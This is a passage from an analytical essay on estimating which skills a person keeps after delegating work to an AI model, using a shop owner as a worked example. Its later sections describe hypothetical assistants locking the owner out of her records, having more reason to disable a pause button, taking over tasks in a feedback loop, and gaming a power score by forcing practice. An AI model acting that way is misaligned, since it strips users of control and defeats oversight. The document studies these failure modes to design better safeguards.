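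The formula has other weaknesses. The estimated chance of success eventually falls close to zero for everyone, but even a complete beginner sometimes succeeds, so the estimator may want to set a minimum. The formula also counts time only from the last use, leaving out any rehearsal since then. The estimator can often do better by applying the decline to the underlying skill and then working out the chance of success at each task.

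Retention models make predictions that later attempts can contradict. With a half-life of 12 months, we would expect only two or three of 20 once-reliable owners to succeed after three years of not doing their accounts. If an outage forced all 20 to do their accounts and 15 succeeded, the assumed half-life would be far too short.

### Borrowing from related skills and similar people

A retention model already uses evidence about other people, because its rate of loss is estimated from their data. Item response models, such as the earlier one that compared arithmetic skill with the difficulty of each problem, use such evidence more systematically. Versions with several abilities also estimate how strongly those abilities correlate, so a skill that someone still uses can be evidence about one they don't.

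Suppose the estimator has test results from a group of shop owners who all stopped doing their own accounts three years ago. Someone of average ability in this group has a 0.60 chance of doing an ordinary month's accounts correctly. The shop owner still works out prices and discounts in her letters, and her ability to do this is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average. If the correlation between the two abilities is 0.5, our best guess is that her bookkeeping ability is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above average. The table shows her resulting chance of success if luck varies as much from attempt to attempt as ability varies between people.

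| Evidence used | Chance at the best guess of her ability | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Results from the group only | 0.60 | 0.08 to 0.97 |
| Her pricing skill, correlation 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.34 to 0.99 |
| Her pricing skill, correlation 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.5 is fairly high for two different skills, but an estimate of one skill from the other would still have a wide range. The correlation must also come from people who use the skills as the person being assessed does. People who do their own pricing and accounts practise both skills, so their abilities in the two may be closely correlated. Someone who has delegated the accounts for three years may have lost some accounting skill but kept their pricing skill. Using the first group's correlation to estimate this person's accounting skill would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

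Burden and colleagues object that item response models measure people relative to a population. Adding people or tasks to the data can change existing scores. If the estimator added 50 accountants to the sample, the shop owner would drop in the ranking without losing any skill. Their own method avoids this because it needs only one subject's results, but the owner's letters are unlikely to be varied enough for it.

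### Outages as accidental experiments

An outage can provide the unaided attempts that a log lacks. It is a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their ability. Unlike in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, nobody assigns the problems, and people can choose to wait until the outage ends.

In the largest published case, a government removed the assistant. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied how software developers worked before, during and after Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT. The data covered 88,022 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. The researchers used difference in differences, which subtracts the change in France and Portugal from the change in Italy over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected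 all three countries equally, such as holidays. The estimate would be wrong if Italian developers' work had been changing differently for some reason other than the ban.

Bonabi and colleagues found that losing access to ChatGPT lowered developers' productivity by 6.4 per cent, as measured by new projects, code changes and proposals to merge changes. Developers also took up new programming languages 8.4 per cent less. Some may have switched to other AI models or used software that disguised their location, but the researchers' checks suggested this made little difference.

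The 6.4 per cent figure does not measure lost skill, because it averages over all developers, including any who never used ChatGPT, and counts activity, not how often attempts succeeded. Developers may have done slightly less because working alone takes longer. ChatGPT had also been public for only about four months, which is little time for a professional skill to fade.

The length of the period matters too. An earlier analysis of the same ban compared the four days before it with the four days after. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, and less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues found instead that novices' productivity benefited most from access. They argue that the earlier analysis covered too few days, because software projects go through repeated rounds of design, coding, testing and feedback. An estimator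 who watches the shop owner through a one-day outage has a similar problem, because the owner may spend that day on work that was already half done.

Customer-support agents who used an AI system that suggested replies are a closer parallel to the shop owner. The suggestions sometimes went down for minutes or hours. When this happened one month after agents got the system, they handled chats barely faster than they had before it. After three months, they were faster even without the suggestions. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. This suggests that using an assistant can build a skill. If so, an estimate that only ever lowers old scores would be too low.

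However, the data from those outages were noisy. Chats were 10 to 15 per cent shorter when the system was working than before it arrived, and 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages. Losing help is unlikely to speed people up, so the chats during outages may have been of a different kind. Comparing results with and without the assistant can reveal this sort of problem.

The working paper *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* uses Reddit discussions to study people's reactions, rather than their performance, when ChatGPT failed worldwide in December 2024. These reactions may show how much people rely on an assistant, but someone who complains loudly may still be able to do the work without it.

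Outages can also narrow Manski's bounds. Suppose the café owner's assistant was down in another 20 weeks. The owner did the accounts alone in 18 of them and got 14 right, so his success rate in those 20 weeks lies between 0.70 and 0.80. If the outage weeks were no harder or easier than the rest, the same range applies to his other weeks, where the bounds were 0.48 to 0.88. An outage range of 0.20 to 0.30 would have been strong evidence against that assumption, because it would not overlap with the original bounds. With only 20 weeks, though, luck could easily shift either end of the outage range by 0.1.

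The assumption is likely to fail when heavy demand causes the outage. If the assistant breaks down at the end of the tax year because every small business is using it, the attempts will come from unusually hard weeks. Short outages have the opposite problem, since people may attempt only the jobs they find easy enough to do right away.

### Inferring capabilities from achievements

Economists who try to measure capabilities in Sen's sense have a similar problem, because surveys record what people do but not what else they could have done. *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities* (Krishnakumar, 2007) treats capabilities as hidden quantities and estimates them with a structural equation model, which links them to their causes and visible results. Krishnakumar fitted the model to country-level data, so her estimates describe national conditions rather than individual people.

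Krishnakumar and Ballon (2008), in *Estimating Basic Capabilities*, applied the approach to a 2002 household survey in Bolivia, looking at children's knowledge and living conditions. They acknowledge that nobody can infer a whole set of options from the single option a person chose. They therefore look for several indicators that each partly reflect how much freedom the person has. In simplified form, their model is

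capability = effects of outside causes + effects of other capabilities + error,

indicator = λ × capability + effects of personal circumstances + error.

The loading λ (lambda) is the expected change in the indicator when capability rises by one unit. For a yes-or-no indicator, such as whether someone can read, the model assumes that the answer is yes when a hidden score crosses a threshold. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have to choose one, for example by setting its variance to 1. With n observed variables, the model can have at most n(n + 1)/2 unknowns, which is 21 for six variables, but staying within this limit doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

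Krishnakumar and Ballon found that the two capabilities strongly influenced each other. Such links would help someone estimate unused skills, because good evidence about one capability would improve the estimate of another. Burden and colleagues doubt that the usual assumptions of structural equation models, such as linear relationships, hold in the real world.

Delegation causes a more specific problem, because choosing not to use a skill can look like lacking it. Suppose the indicator of capability is how much bookkeeping someone does, and we measure both in standard deviations. The shop owner's training and experience predict a capability of 0.5. Having an assistant lowers the amount of bookkeeping people do by 3, so we would expect her indicator to be 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and it is. Because the indicator matches what we expected, a model that includes the assistant leaves her estimated capability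 at 0.5. If we leave the assistant out and give the indicator the same weight as the prediction, the estimate falls to −1.

Real capability sets are never fully visible, so it is hard to tell how well these models work. Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez (2016), in *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models*, tested one on simulated people whose capability sets they knew. These people differed in their characteristics and decisions, and the simulation did not use the equations of the model under test. The estimates were broadly consistent with the true capabilities. Predicting capability from its causes alone worked better than using the usual scores, which also draw on the indicators. Something similar may hold for delegated skills, because delegating changes what the owner does but not her past training. But an estimate based on her training would not account for how much she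 has forgotten since.

*CapMod* (Chávez-Juárez and Krishnakumar, 2021) simulates a larger society, calibrated to the Mexican economy, so that researchers can compare methods on the same data. A method that does well there might still fail for the shop owner if the simulated people leave options unused for different reasons than the owner does.

Another approach compares each person with themselves. Gotoh and Kambayashi (2026), in *Empirical Challenges in the Capability Approach*, used repeated surveys of elderly people in Japan to estimate how much better or worse off they would have been with the option they did not choose, either going out or staying at home. Their fixed-effects models use changes within each person to remove stable differences between people, such as lifelong good health. This only works for people who sometimes do one thing and sometimes the other, so it could use the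 café owner's log but not the shop owner's recent one. The method also estimates welfare rather than the chance of success, and someone may enjoy an activity they would often fail at.

### Simulating the loss of the assistant

Heitzig and Potham suggest having an AI system allow for its own failure. A wrapper around the system's model of the world would add possible failures that the original model leaves out. They describe several kinds of failure, and each draws on different skills.

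In the mildest case, the system stops working, temporarily or permanently, and people need to be able to do the work themselves. The system might also start acting at random, or become corrupted and work against people's power. The shop owner's assistant might then produce accounts full of mistakes, and the owner's ability to notice them could matter more than her ability to prepare accounts from scratch.

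Heitzig and Potham represent corruption by reversing the sign of human power in states where the system is corrupted, so the simulated system tries to reduce that power. They reverse the sign again when the calculation passes from a healthy state to a corrupted one, so the healthy system counts the later damage as a loss.

For the defunct case, they require the failure rate per step to exceed 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the system discounts the future. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99, the rate must be above 1 per cent a month. They don't explain this minimum, but it is sensible because the simulated failure then usually comes early enough for its consequences to matter.

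With a rate of 2 per cent a month and no repairs, for instance, the assistant is out of action for about two thirds of the future, once later months have been discounted. Suppose it is perfect until it fails. The owner's average monthly chance is then about 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.87 for the accounts and 0.47 for the website. The earlier figures for a single afternoon were 0.99 and 0.96. (This is a plain average. Heitzig and Potham's full measure gives more weight to periods when people have little power.)

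The simulation includes her own skills in the estimate but doesn't measure them. The values 0.8 and 0.2 have to come from a model of what she would do after the failure. If that model wrongly assumes her skills are perfect, both averages equal 1, and losing the assistant appears to have no effect on her.

Heitzig and Potham sketch a model of human behaviour that mixes habits with imperfect but deliberate choices. The owner's habit might be to open the assistant, which would not help her during an outage. In their framework, people's behaviour can also depend on the system's past actions, but only through the state of the world. To represent fading skills, the state would have to include something like the number of months since she last did her accounts, along with a retention model. Otherwise, the simulated owner would be as good at bookkeeping after ten years with the assistant as after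 one day. Heitzig and Potham suggest the idea but have not tested it.

### How the methods compare

The ranks below are rough judgements. Data needed includes any model that someone has to build before using the method.

| Method | Data needed (1 = least) | Ease of checking (1 = easiest) | What an estimator can check | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 1: the person's own log | 1 | Whether recorded successes were unaided | The range is too wide to use |
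| Retention model | 2: a dated old result and a rate of loss | 4 | Its predictions, against later attempts | The rate comes from a different kind of skill |
| Outages | 3: attempts during outages and comparable periods without them | 2 | Earlier trends and the mix of tasks | People wait, or find another assistant |
| Reweighting | 4: attempts in every kind of situation | 3 | Overlap, by counting | Some situations have no attempts |
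| Related skills and similar people | 5: results from many people on several tasks | 5 | Predictions for people who attempted both tasks | The group has kept practising |
| Econometric models | 6: a survey with several indicators and causes | 6 | Fit to the survey, and accuracy on simulated people | The model reads a choice as inability |
| Simulated loss | 7: a model of the world and of the person's behaviour for every goal | 7 | Very little until the assistant fails | It repeats errors in the behaviour model |

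For the shop owner's accounts, bounds alone allow anything from 0 to 1, and there are no attempts to reweight. If the estimator is confident the half-life is between 3 and 15 years, a retention model gives 0.50 to 0.87. Estimating from her pricing skill, with a correlation of 0.5, gives 0.34 to 0.99. These ranges are compatible, but that is reassuring only if they come from different evidence. If the same group of former bookkeepers supplied both the half-life and the correlation, an unusual group could have distorted both. A single unaided attempt during a long outage would be independent of that group, so the estimator should look for one in the log before refining either model.

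## What errors in the estimate make an assistant do

Suppose the shop owner's assistant could save itself a little time by moving the shop's records into a format that only it can read. The owner could still write letters, but she could never again do the accounts, the tax return or the website herself. Whether the assistant treats this as a loss depends on how it counts those three skills, which she isn't using.

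### Losses that the calculation misses

If the estimate counts only the skills she uses, she has 0 bits of individual power both before and after the move, so she seems to lose nothing. If it counts the skills she retains, her power falls from 1.03 bits to 0.

In Heitzig and Potham's design, the system chooses partly at random but favours actions that leave people with more long-term power. If one action leaves them with D more bits of power than another, the system is 2^(β_r × D) times as likely to choose it, where β_r sets how strongly the system maximises. The table uses β_r = 5 and assumes that she is the only person affected, her power stays constant after the choice, and the formula's other weights are 1.

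| What counts | Power before | Power after | Loss | Odds of leaving the records alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercised skills | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 to 1 |
| Old record in full | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| Retained skills | 1.03 bits | 0 bits | 1.03 bits | 35 to 1 |
| Retained skills plus the assistant's help | 1.95 bits | 1.89 bits | 0.06 bits | 1.2 to 1 |

In the first row, the system is as likely to lock her out as not, and any small gain elsewhere would make it favour locking her out. The last row uses her true skills but adds an assistant that works on 95 per cent of afternoons. Its help hides nearly all of the loss, so even a correct estimate of her skills does little to protect her if the calculation leaves the assistant switched on.

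An assistant that credits the old record in full protects her records but not her skills, because its estimate would leave out the 0.97 bits she has lost over three years. The assistant could do all three jobs for another decade and still calculate that she had 2 bits. It might also hand the website back to her in a busy week, when she would fail four times out of five.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a limit instead of a goal. The assistant could then pursue another objective, but could not take actions that would push people's expected long-term power below what it would be if their power stayed at its present level. The limit permits the move if the estimate is based on exercised skills, but if the estimate is based on the old record, the limit forbids the move and permits any amount of takeover. Because the limit depends on present power, an estimate that drops each year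 also lowers the limit each year. A limit fixed at the starting level would avoid this, although Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints may be impossible to meet.

The estimate can also affect whether people can switch the system off. In the pause-button analysis, the system has more reason to disable the button if people would lose a lot of power during a pause. With a perfect assistant, the owner has 2 bits of power. She would actually lose 0.97 bits by pausing it, but an estimate that counts only the skills she exercises would put the loss at 2 bits. Underestimating people's skills therefore makes this kind of system less likely to let them pause it.

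### How takeover feeds on itself

An assistant may also use the estimate to decide who should do a job. Suppose the owner gets 80 per cent of customs forms right, the assistant gets 70 per cent right, and she delegates a fifth of them. If delegated forms count as failures, her estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The assistant now appears more accurate than she is, so it takes over more of the forms. Once it does half of them, her estimate falls to 0.40, though her skill hasn't changed. If she then gets out of practice, her skill will start to fall towards the estimate.

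Heitzig and Potham warn that systems like theirs will sometimes have to make performative predictions, meaning predictions that influence the outcome being predicted. A prediction that a person can't fill in a form is performative if the assistant responds by never letting her try.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a similar loop in which people delegate more when AI appears to do better. Let θ be a person's skill, θ_a the AI's skill and p the share of tasks the person delegates, all between 0 and 1. Then

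rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ],

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²].

In the first equation, skill rises with practice and falls with disuse, and Δ sets how strongly disuse lowers it. In the second, delegation rises when the person's expected error is larger than the AI's, and κ (kappa) sets how fast it rises.

If p never changes, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates 30 per cent of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54. If p responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with total delegation. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point between them is

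p = (1 − θ_a) / (1 − θ_a + Δθ_a).

With an AI skill of 0.5, the tipping point is delegating one third of tasks. A person who starts by delegating 30 per cent will eventually do everything alone and do it well, while a person who starts at 37 per cent will lose the skill. With an AI skill of 0.9, the tipping point falls to about 5 per cent. Huang and Vishnoi prove that improving the AI can increase the range of starting points that lead to lost skill. They also show that performance can improve at first and still end up worse than it would have been without AI.

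The model is presented as qualitative. Its extreme outcomes follow partly from the assumption that an unused skill fades to nothing. That assumption doesn't fit the airline pilots who rarely practised basic instrument flying but still did it well. People may also keep a job because they enjoy it, even if an AI system does it better.

In simulations of a similar model, Park, Kim and Han (2026, *The enrichment paradox*) found that making people do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserved 92 per cent more capability than the baseline, and that periodic AI failures raised capability 2.7-fold. These numbers are a poor guide to policy. For each of four fields, the researchers fitted the rate of forgetting to a single measurement, and they acknowledge that this leaves no way to test the fit. For aviation, they treated a 38 per cent failure rate among pilots as a 38 per cent loss of skill, assuming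 that nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks. Even if that assumption is right, a small loss of skill can make many people fail a demanding task, so the two percentages need not match.

Both models probably exaggerate how permanent the loss is. They describe a person by current skill alone, so a former expert whose skill has dropped to 0.2 improves no faster than a beginner at 0.2. Research on relearning suggests the former expert would improve faster. There is also little direct evidence for the whole loop. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that studies linking heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking do not establish that skills declined, because they measured people at a single point in time.

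If the loop exists, user feedback may not stop it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that short-term preferences reward an assistant for saving effort and may reveal little about whether the user's abilities are growing or shrinking. Such preferences favoured the assistant described in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which fills in whatever a writer would predictably write. In a study of 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using it more than a standard assistant. The programmers worked alone before trying the two assistants but not afterwards, so the study can't show any effect on their skills.

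The paper suggests extending the method to agents that act automatically when a person's next action is predictable. Such an agent might take over the letters because the owner writes them so regularly, and the loop could then begin with her best skill.

### Pressure to practise

An assistant rewarded for raising the owner's score may do the opposite and push work back onto her. If only exercised skills count, her score fell each time she delegated a job, so the assistant would have had a reason to refuse the work. Today it could raise her score from 0 to 1.03 bits by getting her to do all four jobs for a while, even if she learned nothing. It might work slowly on the accounts, send daily reminders or make her sit a test before helping with anything else.

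If the estimate counts the skills she retains, the assistant gains nothing by getting her to display them, because the score already includes the 1.03 bits. It still gains by improving her skills, since raising her chance of repairing the website from 0.2 to 0.9 would add 0.46 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to teach people useful skills. But the calculation covers only four office jobs, so it doesn't account for the free weekend she might lose to practice.

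The way an estimator handles uncertainty can also reward testing. Under the earlier belief about her accounts, Beta(3, 2), and with letters as the only other job, an estimator that squares her average chance of success gets 0.444 bits. After one more attempt, it gets 0.447 bits on average, although her skill is unchanged, because the expected gain from a success is larger than the expected loss from a failure. The estimator can avoid this by calculating the bits for each plausible chance of success and then averaging them.

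The main argument for practice is resilience. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) similarly describes people who manage well in routine conditions but become less able to cope with disruption or harder tasks.

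For the shop, this benefit may be small. With the assistant off, the owner would have 1.89 bits if practice had kept her three delegated skills at 0.95, and 0.16 bits if they had all dropped to 0.2. The difference is 1.73 bits, which averages only 0.09 bits per afternoon if the assistant is down one afternoon in twenty. Practice matters more if failures last for months, affect many businesses at once or put other people in danger.

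People can also lose a skill without deciding to. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, observes that individual acts of delegation may each be reasonable but together erode the skill. The person who decides to use AI may also not be the one harmed by it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes a result by Caosun and Aral in which AI use leaves workers worse off over their lifetimes. This can happen when whoever decides on the AI use has a shorter time horizon than the worker, or when a firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker.

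The case against compulsory practice is that people are entitled to let a skill go. The owner might prefer free weekends to being able to repair a website. Handing work to a tool also doesn't always do harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills, and *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know the mathematics. However, a calculator does one step and leaves the rest of the problem to the user, so these findings may not apply to an assistant that does the whole job. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years.

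Better-designed help may make compulsion unnecessary. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested a driving assistant that steers learners towards situations they are likely to learn from. In simulator experiments with 60 people, it produced gains in unassisted skill up to seven times larger than standard shared control did, and led to half as many collisions as practising alone. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports an experiment by Sankaranarayanan that compared unrestricted AI use with AI that gave structured support. The two groups were equally productive while building software, but when they later did maintenance tasks without AI, the unrestricted group failed 77 per cent of them and the structured-support group failed 39 per cent.

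In the shop, the assistant could offer to let the owner do the accounts herself for one month each year and check them afterwards. It should tell her what she might lose by declining, and accept her answer. Compulsory practice is easier to defend for pilots and others whose skills protect the public. Even then, it should be imposed openly by an employer or regulator, not by an assistant that gains from a higher score.

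### Why the score makes a poor reward

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. They therefore propose using the satisfaction floor, a lower bound they compute from logs, as "a monitor rather than a training signal".

A score can rise in many ways without anyone gaining power. Counting letters on white paper and letters on cream paper as separate goals would raise the owner's score from 1.03 bits to 1.60, while teaching her to repair the website would raise it only to 1.49. Heitzig and Potham recognise that listing some goals in many versions distorts the total, and they suggest treating every state in the system's model of the world as a goal. But someone still has to decide how finely that model divides the world, including whether a different paper colour makes a different state.

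The assistant could also gain from an inaccurate model of the owner. In the earlier ten-step example, lowering her assumed error rate from 10 per cent to zero raised her score from 1.09 to 1.58 bits, although she had not changed. Using logs has the same problem if the assistant can influence what they record. For example, an assistant rewarded on the satisfaction floor could score the maximum by steering her towards letters every day and leaving the other jobs undone.

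Heitzig and Potham still propose power as an objective, but they would limit how hard the system maximises it because their measures almost certainly leave out something important. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, don't claim that any of their three measures is a safe objective on its own. These positions are compatible if the system plans with a model of people's power and someone else checks the results with different data. If the model showed the owner's power rising while her unassisted results got worse, the developers would know something was wrong.

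A monitor can also become a reward gradually. If developers keep retraining an assistant until its score on the monitor looks good, they select versions that score well, whether or not users have more power. To guard against this, a separate team could set the list of goals in advance and keep the test tasks from the assistant and its developers. The team should also decide beforehand what to do if the score falls, such as telling the owner and offering her practice.

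### A report with three figures

*The Capability Transfer* argues that output figures can't show whether AI use preserves or erodes skill. It calls for regularly assessing people's skills without AI help and using the results to calculate how long rebuilding those skills would take. A report on the shop owner therefore needs separate figures for what she does, what she could do today and what she could do after practice.

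The example below is a report from October 2026. Its best estimates for retained skills equal the true chances used throughout, though a real estimator would rarely be so accurate. The dates, most of the ranges, and the recovery figures for the accounts and tax return are invented.

| | Demonstrated (exercised) | Retained | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support conditions | Past month, assistant available | One afternoon, usual software, no assistant or practice | Same, after a weekend of practice per delegated job |
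| Letters | 1 (0.95 to 1); October 2026 | 1 (0.95 to 1); October 2026 | 1 (0.95 to 1); October 2026 |
| Accounts | No attempts | 0.8 (0.4 to 0.95); September 2023 | 0.9 (0.5 to 0.98); no relearning test |
| Tax return | No attempts | 0.6 (0.2 to 0.9); January 2023 | 0.8 (0.3 to 0.95); no relearning test |
| Website | No attempts | 0.2 (0.05 to 0.4); June 2023 | 0.9 (0.3 to 0.95); no relearning test |
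| Individual power | 0 bits | 1.03 bits (0.14 to 1.52) | 1.70 bits (0.41 to 1.91) |

The dates show when she last did each job alone. The ranges for retained and recoverable power come from setting every skill to its lowest value, then every skill to its highest, so they are too wide if the errors are independent. The report should also give her power with the assistant switched on, about 1.95 bits, to show how much of what she can do depends on the assistant.

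| Decision | Figure to use | Part of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Describing who does which jobs now | Demonstrated | Best estimate |
| Permanently removing records, software or access | Retained and recoverable | Upper end |
| Relying on her during a sudden outage | Retained | Lower end |
| Ending the service with a month's notice | Recoverable, with the practice time | Lower end |
| Offering her practice | The gap between retained and recoverable | Best estimate |
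| Checking whether her skills are fading | Retained, from repeated tests under the same conditions | Whole range |

The safer end of the range depends on which mistake would do more harm. Before making a change she can't undo, the assistant should assume her skills may have survived, which puts the possible loss at 1.52 bits today or 1.91 after practice. Before leaving her to do the accounts in an outage, it should plan for a 0.4 chance of success and make sure she can get help.
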